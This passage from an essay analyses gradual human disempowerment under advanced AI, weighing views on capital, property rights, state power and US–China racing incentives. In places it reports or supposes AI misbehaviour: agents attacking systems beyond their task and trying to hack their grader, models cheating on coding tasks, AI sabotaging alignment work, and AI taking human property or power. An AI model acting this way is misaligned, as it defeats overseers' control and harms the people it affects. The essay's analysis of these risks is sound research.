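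In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) explains how Kulveit and colleagues apply the idea. In the economy, people lose their wages and then their part in business decisions. In culture, AI systems produce more and more of what people read and watch, and some of it may exploit human weaknesses. The state becomes an efficient bureaucracy run by AI, and citizens no longer take part in it.

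Each loss of human agency makes the others harder to resist. Companies run by AI can lobby against rules that require human approval. People who get their news and much of their companionship from AI may come to find such rules old-fashioned. After years of following AI advice, a government may have no officials left who understand AI-run companies well enough to regulate them.

The change might be hard to notice at first. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI systems acting alone. Each team would still have a human who seemed to be in charge.

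David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, thinks this could happen even if AI systems faithfully followed their operators' goals. In an interview with the podcaster Wiblin, he estimated a 70 to 80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100.

Jedlička finds such forecasts too mechanical because they include every kind of feedback that makes the problem worse and almost none that makes it better, so society in them slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. People usually fight back when they feel threatened, and they react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. For example, a bank can fail because its customers believe it will. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could likewise set off a political upheaval before the technology arrives, which he calls a "social singularity".

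This is a fair criticism, especially of the claim that the winners would lose control, since they have more means to resist than anyone else. But resistance works best while people still have something to withhold, so if Jedlička is right that there will be a fight, it matters a great deal whether it comes early.

### Why owning capital might not be enough

Like Barnett, the AI researcher Beren Millidge expects that people could live very well on the income from their capital, perhaps for centuries. But he thinks they would lose control of the economy even if they owned all of it at the start and everything stayed peaceful.

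One problem is that the valuable kind of capital changes. Before the industrial revolution, the most valuable capital was mostly land. Factories and railways needed land too, but most of the profit went to whoever built them. The capital of the future might be computing power, AI systems or something nobody can name yet, and people who are rich in today's assets would have to switch to it at the right time.

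The usual answer to this problem is to buy a little of everything, which Trammell thinks is already fairly easy. Millidge disagrees because an index fund buys companies that are already large, while most of the growth in an economic revolution comes from new ones.

Owners also find it hard to collect all the value their property creates. A feudal landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, so he could set a rent that took nearly all the surplus. When a factory owner rented the same field, the landlord had no idea how much the factory would earn, so the factory owner kept whatever it earned above the rent. Millidge expects people to understand AI-run businesses even less than landlords understood factories. AI systems that traded on their own account could save and invest what the owners failed to collect.

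Suppose people own everything at first and the economy keeps doubling. With each doubling, independent AI systems capture some of the gain on human-owned capital and keep all of the gain on their own capital.

| Part of each gain that AI systems capture | Human share after 10 doublings | Human share after 50 doublings | Human wealth after 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 78% | 974 times the original |
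| 10% | 60% | 8% | 613 times the original |
| 50% | 6% | 0.00006% | 58 times the original |

People become far richer in every row, as Millidge expects. He also writes that even a 1% leak would eventually dilute the original owners to almost nothing. That is true in principle, but halving their share at that rate would take 138 doublings of the economy, which would by then be more than 10^41 times its present size. His argument therefore depends on a large leak, which he thinks is likely because established owners today probably capture less than half of the value that new industries create.

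The rest now goes mostly to other people, such as the founders of new companies. Humans as a whole would lose it only if AI systems could own property, either legally or because nobody could stop them.

Finally, Millidge argues that ownership is a weak form of control. Shareholders, unlike managers, seldom know what goes on inside a company. If the managers were AI systems that thought faster than any shareholder, people could lose control of their businesses long before they lost the income from them.

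### What happened to the landed aristocracy

Millidge's main evidence is the decline of Europe's aristocracy. In the eighteenth century, landowners dominated politics and held most of the capital, which the new industries badly needed. This put them in a very strong position, yet within one or two hundred years they had become minor figures in most industrial countries.

Their main asset lost most of its importance. Piketty estimates that farmland in eighteenth-century Britain was worth about four times the country's annual income. It is now worth less than a tenth of annual income.

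Readers of Millidge's essay objected that many noble families are still very rich. The Grosvenors, for example, acquired about 500 acres of meadow and marsh west of London through a marriage in 1677. The land became Mayfair and Belgravia, and the family is still among the richest in Britain. But it stayed rich because London happened to grow over its land, so the example fits Millidge's claim that which kind of capital is valuable changes over time.

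The families who stayed rich are also easier to notice and remember than the rest. Another reader pointed out that eighteenth-century Europe had three to four million nobles, about 2% of its population. If even 0.1% of the British population still lived off inherited estates, that would be 68,000 people, and he doubted there are nearly that many. He admitted he had no figures for how a typical landed family had fared. Elsewhere, revolutions and land reforms took many estates outright.

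The families who kept their money mostly lost their power. Britain's hereditary lords could block almost any law until 1911, when Parliament replaced their veto with a power to delay, and most of them lost their seats in 1999. Someone who wants a comfortable life for her grandchildren may find this history reassuring, but it is discouraging for anyone who wants a lasting say in how the world develops.

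The monarchs' decline was also less peaceful than gradual disempowerment suggests. One critic of Kulveit and colleagues notes that Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were beheaded, and that James II was deposed. Later British monarchs gave up their remaining powers without a fight because they knew what had happened to the others. By analogy, AI systems would take over some countries by force, and leaders elsewhere would then surrender. That is closer to the traditional fear of an AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

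### What if the machines are loyal?

The factory owners who overtook the aristocracy were working for themselves. One of Millidge's readers imagines instead that the aristocrats had owned 60% of the capital, and that 60% of all industrialists and workers had been devoted to making them richer. In that case, the aristocrats would probably have kept their position.

Most of Millidge's argument would not hold if AI systems were loyal to their owners. Loyal systems could find the new kinds of capital, bargain hard and explain to an owner what his businesses were doing. It would no longer matter if he knew less than his managers, because his AI managers would act in his interest.

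Tom Davidson develops this reply in his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either require misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its operators do not want) or end with a few humans in power. He can imagine everyone losing control of well-aligned AI, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

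Davidson points out that when wages disappear, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if AI systems earned wages, they might compete until they earned just enough to pay for the computers they ran on, which would leave them nothing to save. Governments could also tax their earnings at more than 50%. AI systems might write all the songs, but people would still choose which ones to pay for. The few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies could ask a truthful AI adviser whether they were about to lose control.

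Kulveit replied by asking whom a government's AI systems would be loyal to. If they served the state as an institution, the people in office might only sign what the systems produced. If they served the president personally, the country would have become a dictatorship, which its citizens and the rest of the state would resist.

Kulveit's example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. It descends from officials who collected customs for medieval kings, and those kings had a good deal of say over the rates and the spending. It still collects money in the king's name, but the king now has almost no influence over the rates or the spending. Kulveit thinks people might likewise receive the income of an AI economy in name only. He also doubts that consumers can keep culture on course, because culture shapes what they want. Anonymous accounts run by people with almost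 no money can already influence what billionaires believe.

Davidson seems right that loyal AI would let some people keep control, but it would protect only the people it was loyal to. An ordinary shareholder whose fund owned a small share of an AI company would have no more authority over the company's systems than she has today. Davidson's argument is therefore a reason to think case B is less likely, but not that case A would be any better for most people.

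He also thinks handing decisions to AI can be good. Human leaders are often selfish or incompetent, and it could be a grave mistake to keep wiser systems out of government. Delegating a decision also doesn't mean losing power if people can take the decision back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it.

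At the end of his notes, Davidson tries to write the best case for the other side and finds it more convincing than he expected. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapting their models. Truthful AI is available, but most people prefer systems that flatter them and play down the risks. Others decide it is fine for AI systems to sometimes pursue their own projects. People who insist on trustworthy AI deploy less of it and start fewer companies, so they own less and less of the economy.

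Whether this could last depends on how quickly alignment improves. Davidson suspects that slightly misaligned AI would be a passing stage, since millions of AI systems would be working on the problem at more than 100 times human speed, and they would either solve it or be misaligned enough to sabotage the work. One of Kulveit's co-authors is less hopeful because he expects safe systems to perform noticeably worse than unsafe ones. Companies might then choose not to use loyal AI even if they knew how to build it.

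### Could the leaders agree to stop?

The winners might see the danger coming and agree to keep control. Davidson thinks this would be fairly easy because there would be few of them, AI could help them negotiate, and they would compete repeatedly, which lets each side punish the other for breaking an agreement.

Suppose two rulers each get 10 units of benefit a year while both insist that humans make the important decisions. If one hands everything to AI, he gets 15 that year. The other then does the same, and from the next year on they get 4 each. Both value next year's benefits at 90% of this year's.

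| What a ruler does | What it is worth to him today |
|---|---|
| Keeps the agreement | 100 |
| Breaks it, and the other soon catches up | 51 |
| Breaks it, and stays ahead for good with 15 a year | 150 |

The agreement collapses if a short lead can become permanent, leaving the other side unable to catch up. Davidson himself considers this possible in his essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest. The agreement would also collapse if neither ruler could tell when the other had broken it.

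Kulveit's co-author adds that rivals who could all gain from an agreement may still fail to reach one, because there is no obviously correct way to divide the gains. He also thinks some leaders would knowingly accept a bad bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years before their AI systems take over. The rulers in the example would hardly hesitate, because they value each year at 90% of the year before, which leaves everything after the first century with about 0.003% of the total value. Once some leaders accepted, others might have to follow to keep up.

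Davidson suggests that, in the worst case, leaders could sit in a bunker while their AI delegates competed on the surface, and take charge of the resources later. This would work only if the delegates gave the resources back.

### Would AI systems respect human property?

Shares are worth something because courts and police will enforce the owner's claim. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that such claims would not survive the arrival of AI systems far more powerful than any state. The Aztecs owned a lot of gold, but that did not stop the Spanish from taking it. AI systems might not need force, since they could persuade people to sign everything away legally. If they set up property rights among themselves, they would have no obvious reason to include humans.

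Large owners could lose their fortunes even if AI were benevolent. The same writer points out that a system that cared about everyone would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took charge.

Developers write rules for their AI models, mostly instructing them to serve their users and obey the law, much as one would instruct a good remote worker. Scott Alexander argues that if future systems followed such rules, the new economy could grow out of the old one, with money and shares intact. He thinks a chief executive would find it very hard to change the rules secretly in his own favour, because the company's safety researchers would have to go along with it.

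The writer answered that today's models still cheat on programming tasks, so they have not really absorbed their rules. Another reader objected that even if models did absorb them, most shareholders would have no influence over the rules during a fast transition, so their property would depend on the executives and officials who did. In *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, some investors become trillionaires but still rank below the few people who control the AI systems.

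Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Barnett's company Mechanize, argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AI systems could have selfish reasons to leave human property alone. Property in Alaska that the federal government doesn't own is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and divide their property, and Alaska could not win a war to prevent it. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because everyone would then wonder who was next, and people would stop working and investing.

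In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a 2026 interview, Assadi gives the example of Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks seized factories and took farmers' crops. He says industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest fell by 40%, and Moscow and Petrograd together lost almost 60% of their people.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, doubted that this would protect people who produced nothing, because AI systems could agree to respect the property of anyone who was still useful and take everyone else's. Assadi replied that AI systems would become obsolete too. If weak systems with savings helped to rob humans for being useless, they would have to worry about being robbed themselves once better systems made them useless. Filan noted that this argument requires AI to keep improving, and that engineers might upgrade old systems instead of replacing them. Assadi answered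 that people might then be able to upgrade themselves too.

On Assadi's argument, people's property would be safest once it had become a small share of total wealth, because AI systems would then gain little by taking it. Suppose AI systems own 99% of the world's wealth and humans own 1%. If the AI systems divided the human share among themselves, each would become about 1% richer. That would not be worth it if the theft created more than a 1% chance that each system would later lose everything in the same way. If humans owned half of the wealth, the AI systems would double their money, and the theft would be worth it unless that chance exceeded 50%.

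Assadi's case depends on many AI systems with different abilities gradually becoming part of the human economy. A single system that could defeat everyone else would not need to reassure anyone. He puts the chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself without needing more chips, at 5 to 10%, which many AI researchers would consider too low.

History supports him only partly. Conquerors have rarely taken everything. Some Indian royal houses, for example, kept their lands under British rule until 1948. But in Tasmania, British colonists killed many of the inhabitants and sent the survivors to a penal settlement. Assadi concludes that the danger is greatest when a very powerful society suddenly meets a much weaker one.

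AI systems would also need to own property, or they would have no stake in the rules. Letting them own it would legalise the transfer of wealth from humans to AI systems that Millidge describes.

### Owners against the state

The winners might lose their property to other humans first. The blogger Fernando Borretti argues in his 2026 essay *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* that machines will make workers unnecessary, then owners, then officials.

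He imagines the year 2036, when machines do all the work and the state enforces property rights. A small class of shareholders owns the machines but has no function, whereas the old aristocracy at least supplied army officers. When a war threatens the country's survival, the government demands the owners' factories, and the owners sue. They have no soldiers and nobody needs their labour, so the government arrests them and takes their shares, and the AI systems keep building missiles under government ownership.

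Borretti's argument directly challenges Assadi's. The Russian economy collapsed because people stopped working when they could not keep what they produced, but Borretti's machines would keep working whoever owned the factory. Borretti and Assadi are picturing different kinds of AI. If the systems are obedient tools, a government can rob their owners without doing much damage to the economy. Systems with savings and interests of their own would have a reason to object, but they would also compete with humans for wealth.

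Borretti also assumes that the machines would obey the government instead of their owner. This is the weakest part of his argument, because a company that trained an army's AI systems might be able to stop them from obeying the government.

This worry was central to a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic's contracts barred the US military from using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. In February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused. In March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

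Anthropic sued. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer answered that a government that didn't trust the model could simply stop buying it.

The courts disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's speech, according to a CNN report quoted in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026). But Anthropic was still fighting a second designation, under a different law, in Washington (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The appeals court there upheld it in September, two to one. In the majority's view, the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing military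 work (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

By then the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work from Anthropic to other systems by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In November, Morse thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

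Neither side won outright. The government showed that it could shut a leading AI company out of military work, but it did not get the contract terms it had asked for, and it did not seize the company or its models. Each could manage without the other because the Pentagon had other suppliers and Anthropic had other customers.

The dispute supports Borretti's view that great wealth does not make a company the equal of a state. But it counts against his idea that a government can simply talk to the machines directly, because the Pentagon was afraid of what the developer might build into them. It was also a mild test, because the United States was not fighting for its survival, judges could still rule against the government, and Anthropic's models still depended on human engineers who could have resigned if the state had taken over.

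### The last people in charge

If Borretti is right that the state would win, its leaders would be the only people left with power. He expects them to lose it because they are slow, have to sleep, and understand only a fraction of the information their AI systems have. If an enemy attacked at night, a system that can respond by itself would have organised the counter-attack before anyone had woken the president. States that keep humans in such decisions would lose wars to states that don't. Eventually, AI systems would give the leaders a report and a list of options, and could already predict which option they would choose.

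This argument is convincing for decisions that must be made quickly, but less so for the choice of goals. A president can let AI systems intercept missiles without letting them decide what the war is for, just as people have long used automatic defences when there was no time to ask anyone. She would lose control only if her goals also put her at a disadvantage, for example because a rival that cared nothing for its own population could spend more on weapons.

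The pressure would also ease if one state or alliance no longer had serious rivals. Its leaders could make decisions slowly and keep human oversight, because no rival could take advantage of it. Extreme relative advantage would then protect them from the competition that Kulveit and Borretti fear. But it would not make their own AI systems loyal, and if those systems turned against them, no rival would be strong enough to help.

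## Is it rational to race for an advantage that may not last?

Presidents and chief executives may join a race even if they see that it could make them lose control, because they are more afraid of what a rival would do with a lead. Someone who works eighty-hour weeks to escape the permanent underclass may be reasoning similarly. Each may be choosing sensibly, even if everyone would be better off with no race.

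### Positional arms races

The economist Robert Frank calls this kind of contest a positional arms race. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005), he explains it with two choices. Most people say they would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house when others have 2,000 than a 4,000-square-foot house when others have 6,000. But most would also rather have four weeks of holiday when others get six than two weeks when others get one. People therefore compete harder over houses than over holidays. Each family works longer to get a bigger house than its neighbours, the neighbours do the same, and their houses end up ranked as before while everyone has less time off.

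Frank compares them to two rival nations that divide their money between weapons and ordinary goods. A nation that consumes less than its rival may feel bad, but one with fewer weapons could lose its independence. So both buy more weapons, and neither becomes safer. If falling behind in ordinary goods were just as frightening, neither fear would outweigh the other and there would be no arms race. *Robert Frank (2008) on Positional Externalities* (2015), a summary of a later paper, reports that he thinks an arms control agreement could leave all sides better off.

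Frank thinks people compete in spending mainly because many rewards depend on relative spending, rather than out of envy. For example, a family that spends less on housing than others in its community may have to send its children to worse schools.

Kashdan and Klein doubt Frank's assumptions that leisure is much less positional than the things people buy and that people cannot find their own ways out of such contests. The first doubt does little to weaken the comparison with weapons, because having less leisure than its rivals does not expose a country to invasion. The second is more relevant, because rivals do sometimes agree on limits.

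### Individuals racing for capital

The scramble for capital before full automation is partly a race for relative position. If 1,000 people want to live on a beach with room for 100 houses and they all double their savings, the same 100 will still outbid the rest, even though all 1,000 gave up evenings and holidays to save more.

But saving to buy more machine-made goods isn't an arms race, because savings, unlike missiles, are useful even when everyone has more of them.

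A person who sacrifices a lot for rank alone needs several things to go right. Suppose she gives up ten years of evenings to get into a secure upper class. She thinks there is a 50% chance that property rights will survive full automation, a 40% chance that they will then protect an upper class she could plausibly reach, and a 25% chance that her extra effort will make the difference. Multiplied, these give her a 5% chance of getting what she worked for. More hopeful estimates would raise that figure, but as long as each is below 100%, her overall chance will be lower than any one of them.

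At least her gamble does little harm to anyone else, since one more diligent saver does not make AI more dangerous. But a company that skips a month of safety tests may put everyone at risk.

### Companies racing to build AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first transformative AI, in which teams can go faster by being less careful. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI works and a 30% chance of disaster.

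A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward that rival. The team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

They then look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety. Suppose there are two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, and µ and e are both 1. If one team lowers its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about a point. Winning instead of its rival is worth s to the team, where s is the chance that the winner's AI works. The cut also adds a point of risk, but that matters only if the team wins, which happens about half the time. Cutting safety therefore benefits the team as long as s is above one half.

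Both teams end up at 0.5, and there is a 50% chance of disaster. Each has an even chance of winning, as it would if both had taken every precaution.

The table shows the chance of disaster when µ is 1, calculated from their formulas. At that value, a team can make up for even the largest possible gap in capability by dropping all its precautions.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
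|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

More enmity makes the race more dangerous in every row, and so does having more teams. More teams can make it safer, though, if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to win. The danger falls when capability counts for more than cutting corners. If µ doubles to 2, the chance of disaster for two fully informed teams at e = 1 drops from 67% to 42%.

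The surprising result is that teams are safest when no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Once they know, a team that is only slightly ahead has to drop most of its precautions to keep that lead.

For example, suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and e is 0.5. The leader can set its safety at 0.4. To overtake it, the second team would have to set its own safety below 0.2, and winning would then be worth less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the second team doesn't try. If the leader were ahead by 0.5, it could take every precaution and still win.

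This gives some support to the view that a careful developer should first get far ahead. It also suggests that publishing exactly how close the competitors are has a downside. But Armstrong and his co-authors note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust rivals would need to agree to slow down.

The model assumes that the first AI decides the whole race and that teams know how much risk they are taking. Real companies release one AI system after another, and a company that comes second this year can come first next year, so any single victory is worth less. But uncertainty about the risk could still make the race more dangerous, because the most optimistic team will probably be the least careful.

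Companies might also compete to be safer. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that after a few do, other companies become much more interested in that practice. This would be a positional race with good side effects. But it can improve only the practices that recruits and customers can see, and Amodei admits that a company has more influence when it is ahead, which also accelerates the field.

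### Why the gamble can look good

A simplified illustration with the same payoffs shows how much depends on enmity. (It is not a result from *Racing to the Precipice*.) Let p be one side's chance of winning and q the chance that people lose control of AI, whoever wins. The value of the race to that side is

(1 − q) × (1 − e(1 − p))

If neither side races, each side's chance of winning, p, is 0.5 and q is 0.1. If one side races, its p rises to 0.6 and q rises to 0.2. If both race, p is 0.5 for each side and q rises to 0.3.

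| | Value at e = 0.5 | Value at e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 0.675 | 0.45 |
| Only this side races | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Only the rival races | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Both race | 0.525 | 0.35 |

Whatever its rival does, racing makes this side worse off at e = 0.5 and better off at e = 1. If both sides race at e = 1, each gets 0.35 when both could have had 0.45. The technology is equally dangerous in both columns, which differ only in how bad each side thinks a rival's victory would be. With these numbers, racing alone makes a side better off once e is above about 0.77.

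The gamble is attractive to a side that believes only relative position counts (e = 1), because disaster seems less bad to it. Its rival wins in half of the outcomes, and it already considers those worthless. It therefore thinks it loses nothing if some of them turn into disasters, and counts the extra danger only in the cases where it would have won. A side that would be fairly content in second place has something to lose whichever side wins.

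A lead that will not last also lowers e. Suppose being behind would be as bad as a disaster, but only for the first fifth of the period this side cares about, after which both sides would live equally well. Then e is 0.2, and racing alone reduces the value from 0.81 to about 0.74. Losing control could be permanent, so risking it for a temporary lead is hard to justify. A supporter of racing has to believe that the winner could make its lead permanent, for instance by outgrowing every other country.

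People on the same side may also disagree about e. A chief executive who wants a place in history might put it at 0.9, while an employee who expects to live much the same whichever company wins might put it at 0.2. On the numbers above, racing alone is a good bet for the executive and a bad one for the employee. The same could be true of a ruler and his subjects, if most of the subjects would lose their agency whichever country won. Citizens of a democracy who might come under the power of a foreign dictatorship have a much better reason to put e high.

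### When should a state care who gains more?

Scholars of international relations had a similar argument at the end of the Cold War. Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that a state may turn down a deal that would make it richer if the deal would make its partner richer still, because the partner could become an enemy. He wrote the value of a deal as

U = V − k(W − V)

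where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is how much the state minds the gap. If a deal brings the state 3 and its partner 5, it is worth 3 to a state with k = 0 and 1 to a state with k = 1. At k = 2 it is worth −1, so the state refuses.

If two states care only about being ahead of each other, no deal can please both. Duncan Snidal argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that this problem shrinks quickly when there are more than two states. If three states have 10 units each and a deal would give two of them 2 more, both would pull ahead of the third. A state that refused all such deals would fall behind those that accepted them.

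In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), Robert Powell traced states' concern with relative gains to the threat of war. In his model, states want only to be well off in absolute terms, but a stronger state may attack a weaker one. If the losses from fighting are low enough, a state that falls behind today may lose what it has tomorrow, so it refuses unequal deals. It can accept them if those losses are high enough to deter every state from starting a war.

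Snidal's reply is more reassuring about AI companies, because there are many of them, than about the United States and China, which are much closer to Grieco's pair of rivals. Powell's argument seems the most useful of the three because it gives the conditions under which e would be high. Nuclear weapons make a war between the United States and China ruinous for both, so for now each can accept the other gaining somewhat more from a deal. Superintelligence would change this if it let one country disarm the other with little harm to itself, for example by finding its missile submarines. A government that expects AI mostly to raise output has much less reason to race.

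### The United States and China

American officials often talk as if e were close to 1. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the country's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Taken literally, this means losing to China would be as bad as any disaster AI could cause. Bessent probably doesn't mean it literally, since he also wants AI companies to be accountable for what they build.

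A stronger argument for racing than staying ahead for its own sake is that restraint may not make the world much safer. House Speaker Mike Johnson says the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. If China kept developing AI anyway, the world would face much of the same danger, and a dictatorship might end up with a lasting lead. Senator Chris Coons fears that China would use a lead to improve its weapons and step up cyberattacks on American industry.

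The illustration can represent this argument if the second side to race adds very little danger, so that q is 0.22 when both race instead of 0.3. Then, even at e = 0.5, a side whose rival is already racing gets 0.585 by joining in and 0.56 by holding back. Both would still prefer that neither raced, which is worth 0.675 to each. In this version, neither side wants to start a race, but each will race if it expects the other to.

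In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma of this sort. If they are right, the main obstacle is that neither country can be sure what the other is doing. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* also blame distrust, and warn that the race could take humanity "off a cliff".

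The best reason to slow down is that extra time could now do a lot to reduce the danger. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful AI goes wrong. Researchers can learn a lot from current models, and he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

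Two developments changed Amodei's mind about the pace. Since about the summer of 2026, AI has been advancing much faster because it increasingly helps build its successors. In an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents also attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over computers across the whole internet.

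Amodei still rejects a full stop, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants companies in democracies to slow down together and the United States to seek an agreement with China while keeping its export controls and its lead. *Racing to the Precipice* supports part of this plan, since a leader with a wide margin can take more precautions without losing its lead. But Amodei's company is one of the leaders, and a slowdown that applied to everyone would put it at less of a disadvantage than slowing down alone.

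China has less reason to like the plan. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites Chinese experts who think both American camps want to contain China and differ only about how. The complaint has some substance, although state media would probably take this line anyway. Amodei is asking China to accept a deal that keeps it behind, and in Grieco's terms, a government with a high k would refuse such a deal even if it made the country safer.

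Bauschard (2026) thinks in *The Race to What?* that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A slightly better model does not obviously lead to military domination, since factories, energy, allies and engineers matter too. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

This objection weakens the simplest case for racing, because e and q probably rise together. A more decisive superintelligence makes it worse to come second, but it may also be harder for the winner to control. If e rises from 0.5 to 1 and racing alone now raises q to 0.3 instead of 0.2, holding back is worth more (0.45) than racing (0.42). A supporter of racing therefore has to argue that AI would be both decisive and controllable, as a system could be if it were very good at hacking and had no goals of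 its own.

The United States may also be unable to keep a lead for long. Elgan (2026), in *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*, points out that China picks up American advances quickly. Its companies use open models, hire researchers, train their own systems on the answers of American ones and reach blocked services through intermediaries, and some resort to theft. If Elgan is right, an American company that rushes ahead also speeds up its Chinese competitors.

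A Chinese lead would probably leak too. Unless a few months' lead proved decisive, leaks on both sides would make coming second less frightening, which would give everyone a reason to slow down.

A country that seemed about to win might also provoke an attack. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state close to superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. Powell's model helps explain why, since a rival that expects to be helpless later has a reason to act while it still can. The prospect of an attack might deter both countries from racing, but it could also start a war.

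By late 2026, the two governments had begun to cooperate without agreeing to slow down. At a summit in Washington in September, they set up a channel for discussing AI's risks and benefits, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). That same month, President Trump had told reporters that "Whoever wins with AI wins." Days after the summit, he reached an accord with American AI companies. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies police themselves.

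When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, published the same day). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

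Chinese views of the danger may be changing too. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned in November that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. The *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down, and the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

One would expect roughly these steps from two governments that each fear a disaster but put e fairly high. Neither gives up much by keeping humans in military decisions, as long as both do it. A government would lose far more if it kept a limit on the speed of research and its rival secretly did not.

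Rivals could also make losing less frightening by agreeing in advance to share the gains. Suppose each side would get a share worth 0.8 to it, whoever won. Neither would then gain an advantage by racing, and the added danger would lower the expected value of each share from 0.72 to 0.64. Such an agreement would work best for people who would be almost as happy with half a planet as with a whole one.

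*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress takes off. One reason is that a side has much less to gain from sharing once it knows it will win. Another is that faster events leave less time to decide. If events had moved ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

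## Which policies protect income, rank or agency?

Rivals who agree in advance to share the gains from AI have less reason to race each other. Similarly, people within a country who are sure of a decent income and a say in the rules have little reason to spend ten years trying to escape the permanent underclass. But a policy that secures their income may not protect their say in the rules.

A monthly payment protects income. Rank is harder to protect, because one person can move up only if somebody else moves down. A policy can at most narrow the gaps between people and keep the ranking from becoming permanent. A policy protects agency if it leaves people able to fight decisions they dislike, including a decision to abolish the policy.

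### Money that the payer can take back

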